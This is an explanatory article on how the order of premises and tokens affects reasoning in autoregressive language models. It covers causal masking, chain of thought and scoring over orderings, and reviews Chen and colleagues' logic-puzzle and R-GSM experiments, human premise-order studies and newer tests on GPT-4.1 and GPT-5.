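# How the Order of Premises and Tokens Affects Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models

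## Background: reading and writing from left to right

Autoregressive language models, including those behind widely used chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one small unit at a time and predict each unit from the ones before it. Because they read the prompt and write the answer from left to right, the order of the material can affect the result. A model may solve a logic puzzle but fail when the same rules appear in a different order. This is called order sensitivity when the reordering doesn't change the correct answer. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) found order sensitivity in the leading models of early 2024, with drops in accuracy of more than 30%. They suggested two possible causes, the left-to-right design and habits learned from training text, but did not determine which was responsible.

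### Tokens, next-token prediction and the chain rule

An autoregressive language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Training uses the same step. At each position of a training text the model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. That is 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty, about 0.7 for one made at 50% and about 4.6 for one made at 1%. Training adjusts the model $q$ to lower the average penalty over texts of $n$ tokens:

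$$L(q) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right]$$

This is enough to model whole texts, because of the chain rule of probability. The probability of a text equals the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Splitting the rest in the same way, again and again, gives

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\,p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\cdots p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

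The chain rule can be applied to tokens in any order. $K$ variables have $K!$ different chain rules, one for each ordering, and all of them yield the same joint distribution (Peharz, 2026, *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*). For example, three tokens could be predicted backward, as $p(x_3)\,p(x_2\mid x_3)\,p(x_1\mid x_2,x_3)$. Left-to-right prediction therefore does not in principle limit what a model can represent. *Distilling Specialized Orders for Visual Generation* (2025) likewise notes that order would not matter for an image generator that captured the true distribution perfectly. Order does matter for real models, which only approximate that distribution.

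Suppose the training data consist of four equally common two-token texts: "Paris France", "Lyon France", "Rome Italy" and "Milan Italy". From left to right, the probability of "Paris France" is 1/4 (for Paris) times 1 (for France after Paris). From right to left, it is 1/2 (for France) times 1/2 (for Paris, given France). Both products are 1/4, but a left-to-right model learns only the first pair of factors. It can still work out the probability of Paris given France by Bayes' rule, which means multiplying the probability of each possible first token by the probability of France after it, then dividing the product for Paris by the sum of all the products. This is easy with four texts, but it can become difficult when the sum has to cover every text that could precede a given ending.

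The chain rule thus guarantees that the information is present, but does not determine how much computation is needed to extract it. Cao and Vempala (2025) make the same distinction in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. Predicting token by token is equivalent to modelling whole documents if one ignores the computation required.

### The causal mask

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that keep an internal state (a long list of numbers) for each token and update these states layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's state using a weighted mix of token states. The causal mask restricts this mix to the token itself and earlier tokens. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) writes the mask as a number added to the raw attention score from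 token $i$ to token $j$. This number is 0 if $j \le i$ and $-\infty$ if $j > i$. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and a score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of exactly zero.

Take a guest list of three tokens, "Ana Ben Cleo", and suppose that all raw scores are equal. The weights in one layer are then:

| State at | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cleo |
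|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cleo | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the guest list is instead "Cleo Ben Ana", the state at Cleo depends only on that name, while the state at Ana depends on all three. The order therefore changes the model's internal states even though the guests are the same.

The mask is needed because training scores the predictions at all positions in a single pass, and without it the state at one position could copy the next token. As a result, the state at an early token never depends on later tokens. *PARTREP* (2026) describes this as an asymmetric flow of information, in which later tokens are richer in context than earlier ones. Every token after the prompt can still attend to the whole prompt. Experiments on model internals are needed to determine whether the mask accounts for much of the order sensitivity that researchers measure.

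### What a model gains by thinking first

Thinking here means reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, either because the prompt asks for it (chain of thought) or because the model was trained to write it. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains the benefit of thinking in terms of depth. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and the state at each token reads only from the layer below, so information can travel at most $L$ steps in one pass through $L$ layers. A longer prompt makes the computation wider but not deeper. When the model writes a token and reads it back in, however, the next pass can build on the result of the last one, so a chain of $T$ tokens gives $T$ passes in sequence.

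In theory, a chain of thought extends what a transformer can compute. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results limit transformers without a chain of thought to computations that constant-depth circuits can carry out, while transformers with an unlimited chain can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer.

He and colleagues tested the idea by having small transformers multiply out a long sequence of elements of a finite group, which is much like tracking a deck of cards through many shuffles. They know the best score any shallow computation can reach on this task. Transformers that wrote down the running product solved every input length, and fell to chance when the researchers erased what they had written. On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, the accuracy of open reasoning models fell by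 between 0.52 and 0.82 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the researchers erased the chain of thought. The benchmark results show that these models depend heavily on what they write, but they are weaker evidence about the tasks, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on them. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an earlier example, a 2021 experiment on grade-school word problems in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% with intermediate steps and 5.2% without.

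Thinking can also help with order sensitivity. A model can copy the premises in the order it needs, so that an early premise appears again after a late one and its tokens can attend to the late one under the causal mask. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) reports that models trained to reason often learn to repeat parts of the user's request, which is at least consistent with this.

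### Why order cannot change what follows

Chen and colleagues illustrate the logic with three premises:

- If A then B.
- If B then C.
- A is true.

The premises "A is true", "if A then B" and "if B then C" together imply C. Each of A, B and C is either true or false, which makes eight possible situations. The first premise rules out the four in which A is false, the second rules out those with A true and B false, and the third rules out those with B true and C false. Only the situation in which A, B and C are all true remains, whichever premise is applied first. The order of premises does matter in some non-classical systems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substructural Logics* explains, but the puzzles in this literature use ordinary logic.

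The order of the premises can change how easy the proof is to find. Forward chaining starts from the known facts. A is true, so the rule "if A then B" gives B, and the rule "if B then C" then gives C. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Bottom-Up Proof Procedure*, compares this to building a house on top of the structure already there. Backward chaining starts from the question of whether C is true. C is true if B is, B is true if A is, and A is given.

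Forward order suits forward chaining. It lists premises in the order the solution uses them, as in "A is true; if A then B; if B then C", so a reader can draw each conclusion immediately. Backward order is the exact reverse, and it suits backward chaining if the reader already knows the question. In the prompts of Chen and colleagues, the question comes after the rules. The causal mask therefore prevents the question from affecting the model's states at the rules, and the model can search backward only after it has read the whole prompt.

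### When order carries meaning

Reordering is a fair test only if the right answer stays the same, and in stories it often does not. Consider this problem:

> Ana has 20 coins. She loses 4 coins. She gives half of her coins to her brother. How many does she have left?

The answer is 8, but swapping the second and third sentences changes it to 6. No word such as "then" marks the sequence, so readers assume that the events happened in the order they are told. The standard account of this habit in the philosophy of language goes back to Paul Grice's maxim of manner. *Applying the maxims* gives the example "Bo walked to his desk, sat down, and got up", from which a hearer infers that Bo did these things in that order. So a model that changes its answer when someone reorders the sentences in Ana's story is reading correctly.

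Chen and colleagues therefore left out arithmetic problems whose sentences follow a series of events and can't be reordered without changing the answer. The problems they kept can still come close to this. In one, Thomas withdraws 1,000 dollars in 20-dollar bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it into 5-dollar bills, which leaves him with 240 bills. The rewritten version moves the loss to the end and says that it happened "while getting home". This wording keeps the order of events clear, so the answer is still 240, but the model output shown in the paper subtracts the 10 bills last and arrives at 290. The test is strictly fair, but a hurried person might make the same mistake, and some of the drop in accuracy on problems like this probably comes from awkward storytelling.

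Other kinds of test need similar screening. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) shuffled the images in multi-image questions and had to exclude 52 of the 70 items in one dataset because the question or the answer options referred to an image by its position. Multiple-choice options such as "all of the above" cause the same problem, since their meaning changes when they are listed first.

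### Presentation, training and generation order

Three different orders can affect a model, and experiments on one do not automatically carry over to another.

Presentation order is the order in which a prompt lists its parts. Leviathan and colleagues note that a prompt often performs differently when the context comes before the question than when it comes after. When the context comes first, the model processes it without access to the question.

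Training order is the order in which the parts of a fact appeared in the training text. The best-known example of its effect is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" tends to fail when asked for A given B. This failure comes from the order of A and B in the training data, not from the arrangement of the prompt.

Generation order is the order in which a model writes the parts of its answer. Cao and Vempala give the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...". To continue it, a model must factor the number. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this when the number is the product of two very large primes, and there probably isn't one. A program free to choose its own order could avoid factoring by picking the two primes first, multiplying them and then printing the same sentence.

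### Scoring a model over several orderings

A single accuracy figure comes from a single ordering, so researchers run each problem several times with the material rearranged. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model solves problem $i$ under ordering $j$, and 0 if it does not. Average accuracy is the mean of $c_{ij}$ over all problems and orderings. Accuracy on the worst ordering is the lowest score that any one ordering produces across the whole set of problems:

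$$\min_j \,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{ij}$$

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, use a stricter measure that they call worst-case accuracy, the share of problems the model gets right under every ordering:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j\, c_{ij}$$

Flip rate ignores correctness and counts the share of problems on which reordering changes the model's answer. (Liu and colleagues use a pairwise version, the share of pairs of orderings that disagree, which gives lower numbers.)

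These scores can differ widely. For example, three models might each be tested on four problems under the same four orderings. Model P always solves three of the problems and always gives the same wrong answer to the fourth. Model Q misses one problem under each ordering, a different one each time. Model R solves all four problems under three orderings and none under the fourth.

| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst ordering | Right under every ordering | Flip rate |
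|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Q | 75% | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| R | 75% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An ordinary benchmark run with one ordering could not distinguish P from Q. It would score R at either 100% or 0%, depending on which ordering the benchmark's designers happened to choose.

Real models show milder versions of the same gap. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the answer options of questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. GPT-4.1 mini was 81.84% accurate and changed its answer on 20.26% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate, at 84.47%, but changed its answer more often, at 22.54%. When GPT-4.1 mini answered in its own words before seeing the options, its rate of changed answers fell by 7.63 percentage points, while its accuracy barely changed.

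Flip rates need care for two more reasons. First, they depend on how many orderings the researchers try, because each extra ordering is another chance to catch a change. Worst-case accuracy has the same weakness, so testing only a few orderings understates the problem. Second, a model may give different answers to an identical prompt because of randomness in how it runs, so an uncorrected flip rate mixes the effect of order with noise. Paruchuri and colleagues control for this by sending the same ordering six times, measuring how often the answer changes, and subtracting that figure from the flip rate under reordering.

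## Permuting the premises of logic and arithmetic problems

Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford published the experiment that opened this line of research at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. They reordered the rules of logic puzzles and the sentences of school arithmetic problems, and compared how four models did on the different versions: GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo from OpenAI, and PaLM 2-L and Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google. Newer models have replaced all four, so the scores describe early 2024. The logic results hold up well, but the arithmetic results probably overstate the effect because of how the researchers found their reordered problems.

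In every run the model took the most probable token at each step (a temperature of 0) and saw no worked examples.

### The logic problems

Each logic problem is about a person named Alice and a set of made-up properties. The prompt lists rules such as "If fum, then wozz", then facts such as "Alice is duve", and ends with the question of whether Alice is wozz. Each rule has one, two or three conditions, and solving a problem requires only modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). Since the words are meaningless, knowledge about the world doesn't help a model find the answer. The problems are also unlikely to be in the model's training data, because a program generated them.

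The format comes from an earlier benchmark, SimpleLogic, which asks only whether the conclusion is true or false. In Chen and colleagues' version, the conclusion always follows from the premises, and the model must write out the proof, citing the fact or rule used at each step. An answer counts as correct only if the whole proof is valid, so a single invented fact or rule makes it wrong. Guessing, which would score about 50% on true-or-false questions, would therefore score almost nothing.

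The strict grading sometimes looks harsh. In one printed example, GPT-3.5-turbo was given the rules "If chefe, then jite" and "If jite, then chade", and it cited a rule that was not on the list, "If chefe, then chade". The researchers mark this as a hallucinated rule, although it follows from the two real ones and a human marker might have taken off only a point for the skipped step.

Each proof uses between 4 and 12 rules, with 200 problems at each of the nine lengths. Each problem appears in five orderings, and each ordering appears with 0, 5 and 10 distracting rules that the proof does not use. The 1,800 problems therefore yield 27,000 prompts, 15 for each problem. Unless stated otherwise, the distracting rules are scattered among the useful ones.

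### Grading the orderings with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings of the same items agree. Here one ranking is the forward order and the other is the order in the prompt. Take every possible pair of rules. Let $K$ be the number of pairs that keep their forward order in the prompt and $R$ the number that are reversed. Then

$$\tau = \frac{K - R}{K + R}$$

For example, suppose that A is true and the four rules are:

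1. If A then B.
2. If B then C.
3. If C then D.
4. If D then E.

Four rules make six pairs. If the prompt lists them as 2, 4, 1, 3, then three pairs keep their forward order (2 before 4, 2 before 3, 1 before 3) and three are reversed (2 before 1, 4 before 1, 4 before 3). So $\tau = (3-3)/6 = 0$. Other lists give other values:

| Order in the prompt | Reversed pairs | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (forward) | 0 | 1 |
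| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 4 | −0.33 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (backward) | 6 | −1 |

Chen and colleagues used τ values of 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, and in some comparisons they pooled the middle three as "shuffled". The values must be approximate for some numbers of rules, since no ordering of four rules has a τ of exactly 0.5.

Tau is also only a rough measure of how much searching a list requires. A reader going left to right through the list 3, 4, 1, 2 can apply rules 1 and 2 on the first reading and rules 3 and 4 on the second. The list 2, 4, 1, 3 takes three readings, even though its tau is closer to that of the forward order.

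### Accuracy by ordering

The table shows the share of fully valid proofs on problems that need 12 rules. Chen and colleagues tested only the two stronger models on the versions with distracting rules.

| Model | Distracting rules | Forward (τ = 1) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | Backward (τ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 80.5% | 49.5% | 61.5% | 60.5% | 72.5% |
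| GPT-4-turbo | 10 | 57.5% | 33.0% | 42.0% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 0 | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 5 | 64.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% | 33.5% | 32.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 10 | 36.5% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0 | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Forward order has the highest score in every row, by margins too large for chance. Each score comes from 200 problems, so a score near 80% has a standard error of just under three points. Scores also vary somewhat between runs. The same condition (GPT-4-turbo, 12 rules, forward order, no distracting rules) has a score of 98.0% elsewhere in the paper instead of 96.5%. Gaps of two or three points between columns could therefore be noise, but gaps of twelve or more are reliable.

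The effect depends heavily on the length of the proof. With four rules and no distractors, GPT-4-turbo scored 100% on forward lists, 100% on backward lists and 99.8% on shuffled ones. Weaker models are affected in shorter proofs. At seven rules, Gemini 1.0 Pro fell from 65.5% on forward lists to 22.5% on shuffled ones. By 12 rules, it and GPT-3.5-turbo were close to zero on everything except the forward order, and the size of the drop at that point mostly reflects how low their forward accuracy already was.

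Whole-proof scoring also magnifies small differences in per-step accuracy. Under the simplifying assumption that a proof has 12 steps, each succeeding or failing independently, GPT-4-turbo's 96.5% accuracy in forward order corresponds to an error rate of about 0.3% per step, and its 82.0% at τ = 0 to about 1.6%. The model still gets nearly every step right when the premises are shuffled, but it is more than five times as likely to make an error at any given step, which is why order matters so much in long proofs.

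Distracting rules lower accuracy at least as much as reordering the premises does. Adding ten of them reduced GPT-4-turbo's forward score from 96.5% to 57.5%, a larger drop than any reordering caused in that model. Chen and colleagues also report that distractors magnify the effect of order, but at 12 rules this is not consistently true in percentage points. The gap between PaLM 2-L's forward and backward scores is 30.5 points without distractors, 31.5 with five and 21.0 with ten. As a share of the forward score, the gap does grow, from about a third to well over half.

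The effect of backward order varied across the four models. GPT-4-turbo generally did better on backward lists than on shuffled ones. With 10 rules and no distractors, it scored 92.5% on backward lists and 82.5% on shuffled lists with τ = 0. With 12 rules, the difference was within the noise without distractors, but with five distractors it scored 72.5% on backward lists and averaged 57.2% on the three shuffled orders. PaLM 2-L usually did worst on backward lists. GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro tended to follow GPT-4-turbo's pattern, but less consistently.

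Chen and colleagues suggest that the backward order helps because it suits backward chaining, a search that starts from the question. That is plausible, since each rule the search needs comes right after the last one. But the order's regularity could also explain the benefit, because a model reasoning forward from the facts can find each next rule just before the one it last used, without searching. Accuracy scores alone can't separate these explanations. They do show that disorder, and not only distance from the forward order, hurts GPT-4-turbo. They also count against the idea that all models that read left to right must do better on the same orders, because PaLM 2-L also reads left to right but is affected differently by order.

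### Mistakes in the logic proofs

Chen and colleagues sorted the failed proofs into three types. In a wrong refutation, the model declares that the conclusion doesn't follow. In a rule hallucination, it uses a rule that is not in the problem, and in a fact hallucination it relies on a fact that the problem neither states nor implies at that stage. Invented rules account for between 1.5% and 14.5% of all answers, depending on the model and the order. The two other types vary more:

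| Model | Wrong refutation: forward | τ = 0 | backward | Invented fact: forward | τ = 0 | backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 8.5% | 21.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 35.5% | 34.5% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 28.0% | 34.0% | 27.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% | 60.5% |

Their explanation is that models tend to use the rules in the order in which they are listed. When the next rule doesn't apply yet, the model may make up the missing fact to make it apply. PaLM 2-L fits this explanation best, since its rate of invented facts climbs steadily as τ falls. GPT-4-turbo's rate jumps as soon as the rules are out of forward order and stays at roughly 10% to 12%. On shuffled lists, GPT-3.5-turbo gave up more often than it invented facts, so the explanation covers only part of its failures.

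The paper's opening example shows a model giving up. To prove that Alice is wozz, a solver can go from feg and tess to rabe, then to thoxe, to vepe, to nup, to hepe and to kere. A side branch leads through dax and ire to wope. Kere and wope together give fum, and fum gives wozz. With the rules in forward order, GPT-4-turbo found the proof. The shuffled version opens with "If nup, then hepe", which is no use until the solver has derived thoxe, vepe and nup. GPT-4-turbo wrote that it had not found a clear path to fum and concluded that nobody could say whether Alice was wozz. (One of the distracting rules, "If jag and kone, then thoxe", is actually a shortcut, because Alice is both jag and kone. "Forward order" always means the order of one particular proof.)

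In all of these cases, the models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for a derivation. Doing so lets a model copy the rules in a better order, but these models often followed the order given. Chen and colleagues see a parallel in earlier work on long addition, in which transformers learn more easily when the digits come in the order the calculation uses them.

### Position in the prompt as a rival explanation

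Language models can also be sensitive to where useful information sits in a prompt. In "Lost in the Middle" (2024), N. F. Liu and colleagues found that models use information in long prompts best when it is near the beginning or end, and worst when it is in between. Reordering the rules also changes their positions in the prompt, so position rather than relative order could in principle explain the results.

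Chen and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2-L and ten distracting rules. They kept the relevant rules together as a block, put the block at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the problem, and varied the order within it:

| Relevant rules | Order within the block | Block at the beginning | Block in the middle | Block at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Forward | 68.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
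| 8 | Shuffled | 45.5% | 44.5% | 45.5% |
| 8 | Backward | 40.0% | 39.0% | 40.0% |
| 12 | Forward | 36.5% | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| 12 | Shuffled | 16.0% | 18.5% | 19.5% |
| 12 | Backward | 17.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |

Moving the block changed accuracy by at most 3.5 points, and usually by one or less. Changing the order inside the block lowered accuracy by 15 to 28 points. The prompts were also no more than 300 tokens long, whereas the lost-in-the-middle problem occurs in long prompts.

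The control also shows, though the paper does not discuss it, that the number of tokens between relevant rules made little difference, at least over these short distances. In the main runs, distractors were scattered among the relevant rules, and PaLM 2-L scored 68.5%, 39.5% and 46.7% on forward, backward and shuffled lists of eight. It scored nearly the same when the relevant rules were in one block, so their relative order accounted for most of the effect on accuracy. The same check on GPT-4-turbo would have been useful, since its preferences among the non-forward orders were different.

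### R-GSM: reordered school arithmetic

For the second half of the study, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called R-GSM from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. They took test problems with at least five sentences and dropped those whose sentences could not be reordered without changing the answer. They rearranged the sentences in the rest by hand, leaving the last one in place and making small edits for grammar. This gave 220 pairs, each with an original problem and a reordered version. Of these problems, 133 have five sentences and none has more than eight. The models received each problem with no added instructions.

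All four models did worse on the reordered versions. The paper gives percentages, both for all 220 problems and for the ones each model had solved in their original form. Together they are enough to work out how many problems went from right to wrong and how many went the other way:

| Model | Original | Reordered | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 | 1 |
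| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

The last column shows that Gemini 1.0 Pro got 43 of the original problems wrong but solved 20 of them when they were reordered. Chen and colleagues attribute such cases to GSM8K's problems not always being written in the easiest order. That must be true of some, but part of the effect is probably that a weak model's answer to a hard problem changes with any change in wording.

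In two of the models, reordering the premises reduced accuracy more on problems with longer solutions. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on problems with six or more steps fell from 89.8% to 73.5%, but there are only 49 such problems, so the drop was from 44 correct answers to 36. For PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5-turbo, the drop was about the same at every solution length.

The story of Thomas and his banknotes, from the background section, is the paper's main example. All four models solved the original and all four failed the reordered version, in which the loss of ten bills comes in the last sentence before the question. The two calculations run like this:

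| Event | Correct calculation | Model's calculation on the reordered text |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills | 50 bills | 50 bills |
| Loses 10 bills on the way home | 40 bills | (not yet read as an event) |
| Spends half of the remaining bills | 20 bills | 25 bills |
| Triples his money | $400 becomes $1,200 | $500 becomes $1,500 |
| Changes it all into 5-dollar bills | 240 bills | 300 bills |
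| Loses 10 bills | (already counted) | 290 bills |

The model's answer of 290 would be correct if Thomas lost ten 5-dollar bills at the very end. The words "while getting home" count against that reading, and so does the phrase "the remaining bills" in the second sentence, which makes sense only if some bills are already gone. The model quoted the word "remaining" but still took half of all 50 bills.

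Chen and colleagues call this mistake a temporal error, the most common error type they identified. It accounts for 45.0% of the cases in which GPT-4-turbo solved the original problem but failed the reordered version, 34.8% for PaLM 2-L, 29.5% for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 21.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. A smaller group of errors involves unknown quantities. In a problem about pets, the number of gerbils depends on the number of fish, which the reordered text mentions only later. GPT-3.5-turbo used the number of rabbits, which it had just calculated, in place of the number of fish.

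For every model except GPT-4-turbo, more than half of the failures fall under "Others". Some of these look like the same tendency in another form. In a probability problem about whether a pupil called Marcus must hand in his homework, the model computes the final probability right after the sentence about what happens if the normal teacher comes in. The next sentence is needed first, to work out how likely that teacher is to come. In a problem about 75 cars of several colours, GPT-4-turbo introduces a relationship between the yellow and blue cars that the text doesn't state, then subtracts only the red and green cars from the total, leaving out the blue ones.

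Reordering did no harm in problems whose sentences don't depend on one another. One of these problems is to calculate the cost of painting a room, given the sizes of the walls and the price and coverage of a gallon of paint. All four models solved both the original and the reordered version.

### How the choice of orderings biases R-GSM

The accuracy drops on R-GSM do not measure the effect of an average reordering. To speed up the rewriting, Chen and colleagues wrote a small program that tried alternative orderings of a problem until a model gave a wrong answer. If that ordering kept the correct answer unchanged, they could base the rewritten version on it. They do not name the model or say how many of the 220 problems came from this search.

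Such a search finds failures even when order has no effect. Suppose that a problem has six valid alternative orderings and that a model fails on each with a probability of 5%, purely by chance. The probability that it fails on at least one of the six is $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%. A benchmark made of the orderings found this way would show a large drop even for a model with no order sensitivity. R-GSM therefore tests performance on bad orderings more than on typical ones.

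The bias should be weaker for models that were not used in the search, because an ordering that one model fails by chance may not cause another to fail. The paper refers to "the LLM" in the singular. If the search used only one model, then three of the four drops come from models for which the orderings were not tuned, and those drops were still between 7 and 15 points. That suggests a real ordering effect. Testing other models doesn't remove the bias, though, since the search may also have favoured versions that are awkward for any reader, as the banknotes problem arguably is.

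The paper's second results table is further restricted, for each model, to the problems that model solved in their original form, so every model starts at 100%. On the reordered versions, GPT-4-turbo scores 89.9%, PaLM 2-L 87.9%, Gemini 1.0 Pro 74.6% and GPT-3.5-turbo 64.9%. Scores that start at 100% can only fall, and a model that solves 80% of problems in any wording, with some luck in which ones, would also appear to do worse on a second wording. Selecting the problems that each model first got wrong would instead make reordering look like an improvement. The full set of 220 problems is the fairer comparison.

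The models may also have seen GSM8K's test problems, or close copies, in their original wording during training, since the dataset is public. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a new set of problems similar in style and difficulty, to measure how much of the models' success on GSM8K came from memorization. If a model partly remembers a problem, any rewriting will lower its accuracy, even if the order stays the same. Rewording each problem while keeping its sentences in order would measure this effect. R-GSM has no such control, so its drops in accuracy combine the effect of order with any effect of unfamiliar wording.

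None of these objections applies to the logic problems. The researchers chose the orderings by τ before testing any model, used the same five values of τ for every problem, and kept all the results whether or not a model had failed. The forward version was as new to the models as the shuffled one. The drops of 12 to 20 points for GPT-4-turbo at 12 rules and up to 30 for PaLM 2-L are therefore much better evidence that order matters than the 9-point drop on R-GSM. However, the puzzles are artificial and unlike the problems most people need to solve.

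### Premise order in human reasoning

Chen and colleagues say that people also prefer some premise orders, but that language models are much more sensitive to order. The human studies they cite are older and used much smaller problems.

Girotto, Mazzocco and Tasso (1997), in *The effect of premise order in conditional reasoning*, ran eight experiments on inferences from a single rule. People find modus tollens, the inference from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p", harder than modus ponens. They drew its valid conclusion significantly more often when "not q" came before the rule. Swapping the rule and the fact made no difference to modus ponens.

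The researchers had predicted this from mental model theory, which holds that people reason by picturing the situations a statement allows. On hearing "if p then q", people don't at first picture the case in which q is false, and putting "not q" first forces them to. Two further experiments support the explanation. The advantage disappeared with rules of the form "p only if q" and with two-way conditionals, which, according to the theory, lead people to picture the "not q" case from the start. Order also had no significant effect on the fallacies people commit with conditionals.

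People prefer premises in an order that lets them draw a conclusion as soon as they have read each one, according to Chen and colleagues' summary of a chapter by Dekeyser and colleagues in *Deductive Reasoning and Strategies* (2000). The chapter calls this preference co-reference. It is the closest human counterpart to the forward order, but preferring one order does not mean getting the answer wrong in another.

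Other experiments did find differences in accuracy. Mackiewicz, in *Reasoning from promises presented in different orders*, showed people three premises one at a time. They were slower and less accurate when the order required them to keep several possible situations in mind than when they could update a single one. Van der Henst (1999), in *The mental model theory of spatial reasoning re-examined*, gave people descriptions of spatial layouts in which one premise left the arrangement open. The problems were easier when that premise came last rather than first. People, then, are also sensitive to order, at least when the premises arrive one by one or leave several possibilities open.

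The result most relevant to the logic puzzles is that order did not affect modus ponens in people, since this is the only inference the puzzles need. Chen and colleagues rely on it when they describe the models' behaviour as unlike that of people. The comparison is loose, because Girotto and colleagues moved one fact around one rule, whereas the models had to sort through up to 22 rules whose order also changed. GPT-4-turbo also had no trouble with order when a problem needed only four rules and had no distractors. None of these studies tested people on a 12-rule puzzle in shuffled order, and many would probably lose their place, particularly without pencil and paper.

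## Permutation tests on newer models

Premise order still affects the models of 2025 and 2026, though the effect looks much smaller than the drops of more than 30% that Chen and colleagues measured in early 2024. In the one test that corrects for random variation, shuffling the premises changed the answers of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on only about 3% or 4% more problems than repeating the same prompt did. Models that think at length before answering do even better on simple puzzles, but thinking does not help on every kind of problem.

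The comparison with 2024 is rough because none of the newer studies reruns the old logic puzzles on a leading commercial model. Some papers still rely on the old figure; *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), for example, cites it as the strongest direct evidence that the order of reasoning matters. The most recent model in the newer studies is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the prompts it was given changed both the wording and the order of the premises. The most recent model with a separate score for reordering is GPT-5.2. Stronger models than both have since been released.

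### Shuffling the facts about a queue

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote a program that generates puzzles about people standing in a line. Each prompt lists the people's names, gives one sentence for each pair of neighbours, such as "James is in front of Andrew", in random order, and ends with a question about whether one person is in front of another. There are 200 puzzles at each of nine line lengths, from 4 to 1,024 people. The models had to answer yes or no immediately. GPT-4.1 does not think before answering, and the researchers set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, at which it produced no thinking tokens.

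The model then received each puzzle a second time. In some versions the sentences were in a new random order, and in others they were reworded, so that "James is in front of Andrew" became "Andrew is behind James". The table shows accuracy on the second prompt and how often the answer differed from the first.

| Second prompt | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 changed answers | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 changed answers |
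|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 93.4% | 3.6% | 95.0% | 6.3% |
| Sentences reshuffled | 93.2% | 7.4% | 93.6% | 8.9% |
| Every sentence reworded, same order | 84.1% | 19.8% | 82.4% | 18.6% |
| Reworded and reshuffled | 84.1% | 20.3% | 82.9% | 18.8% |

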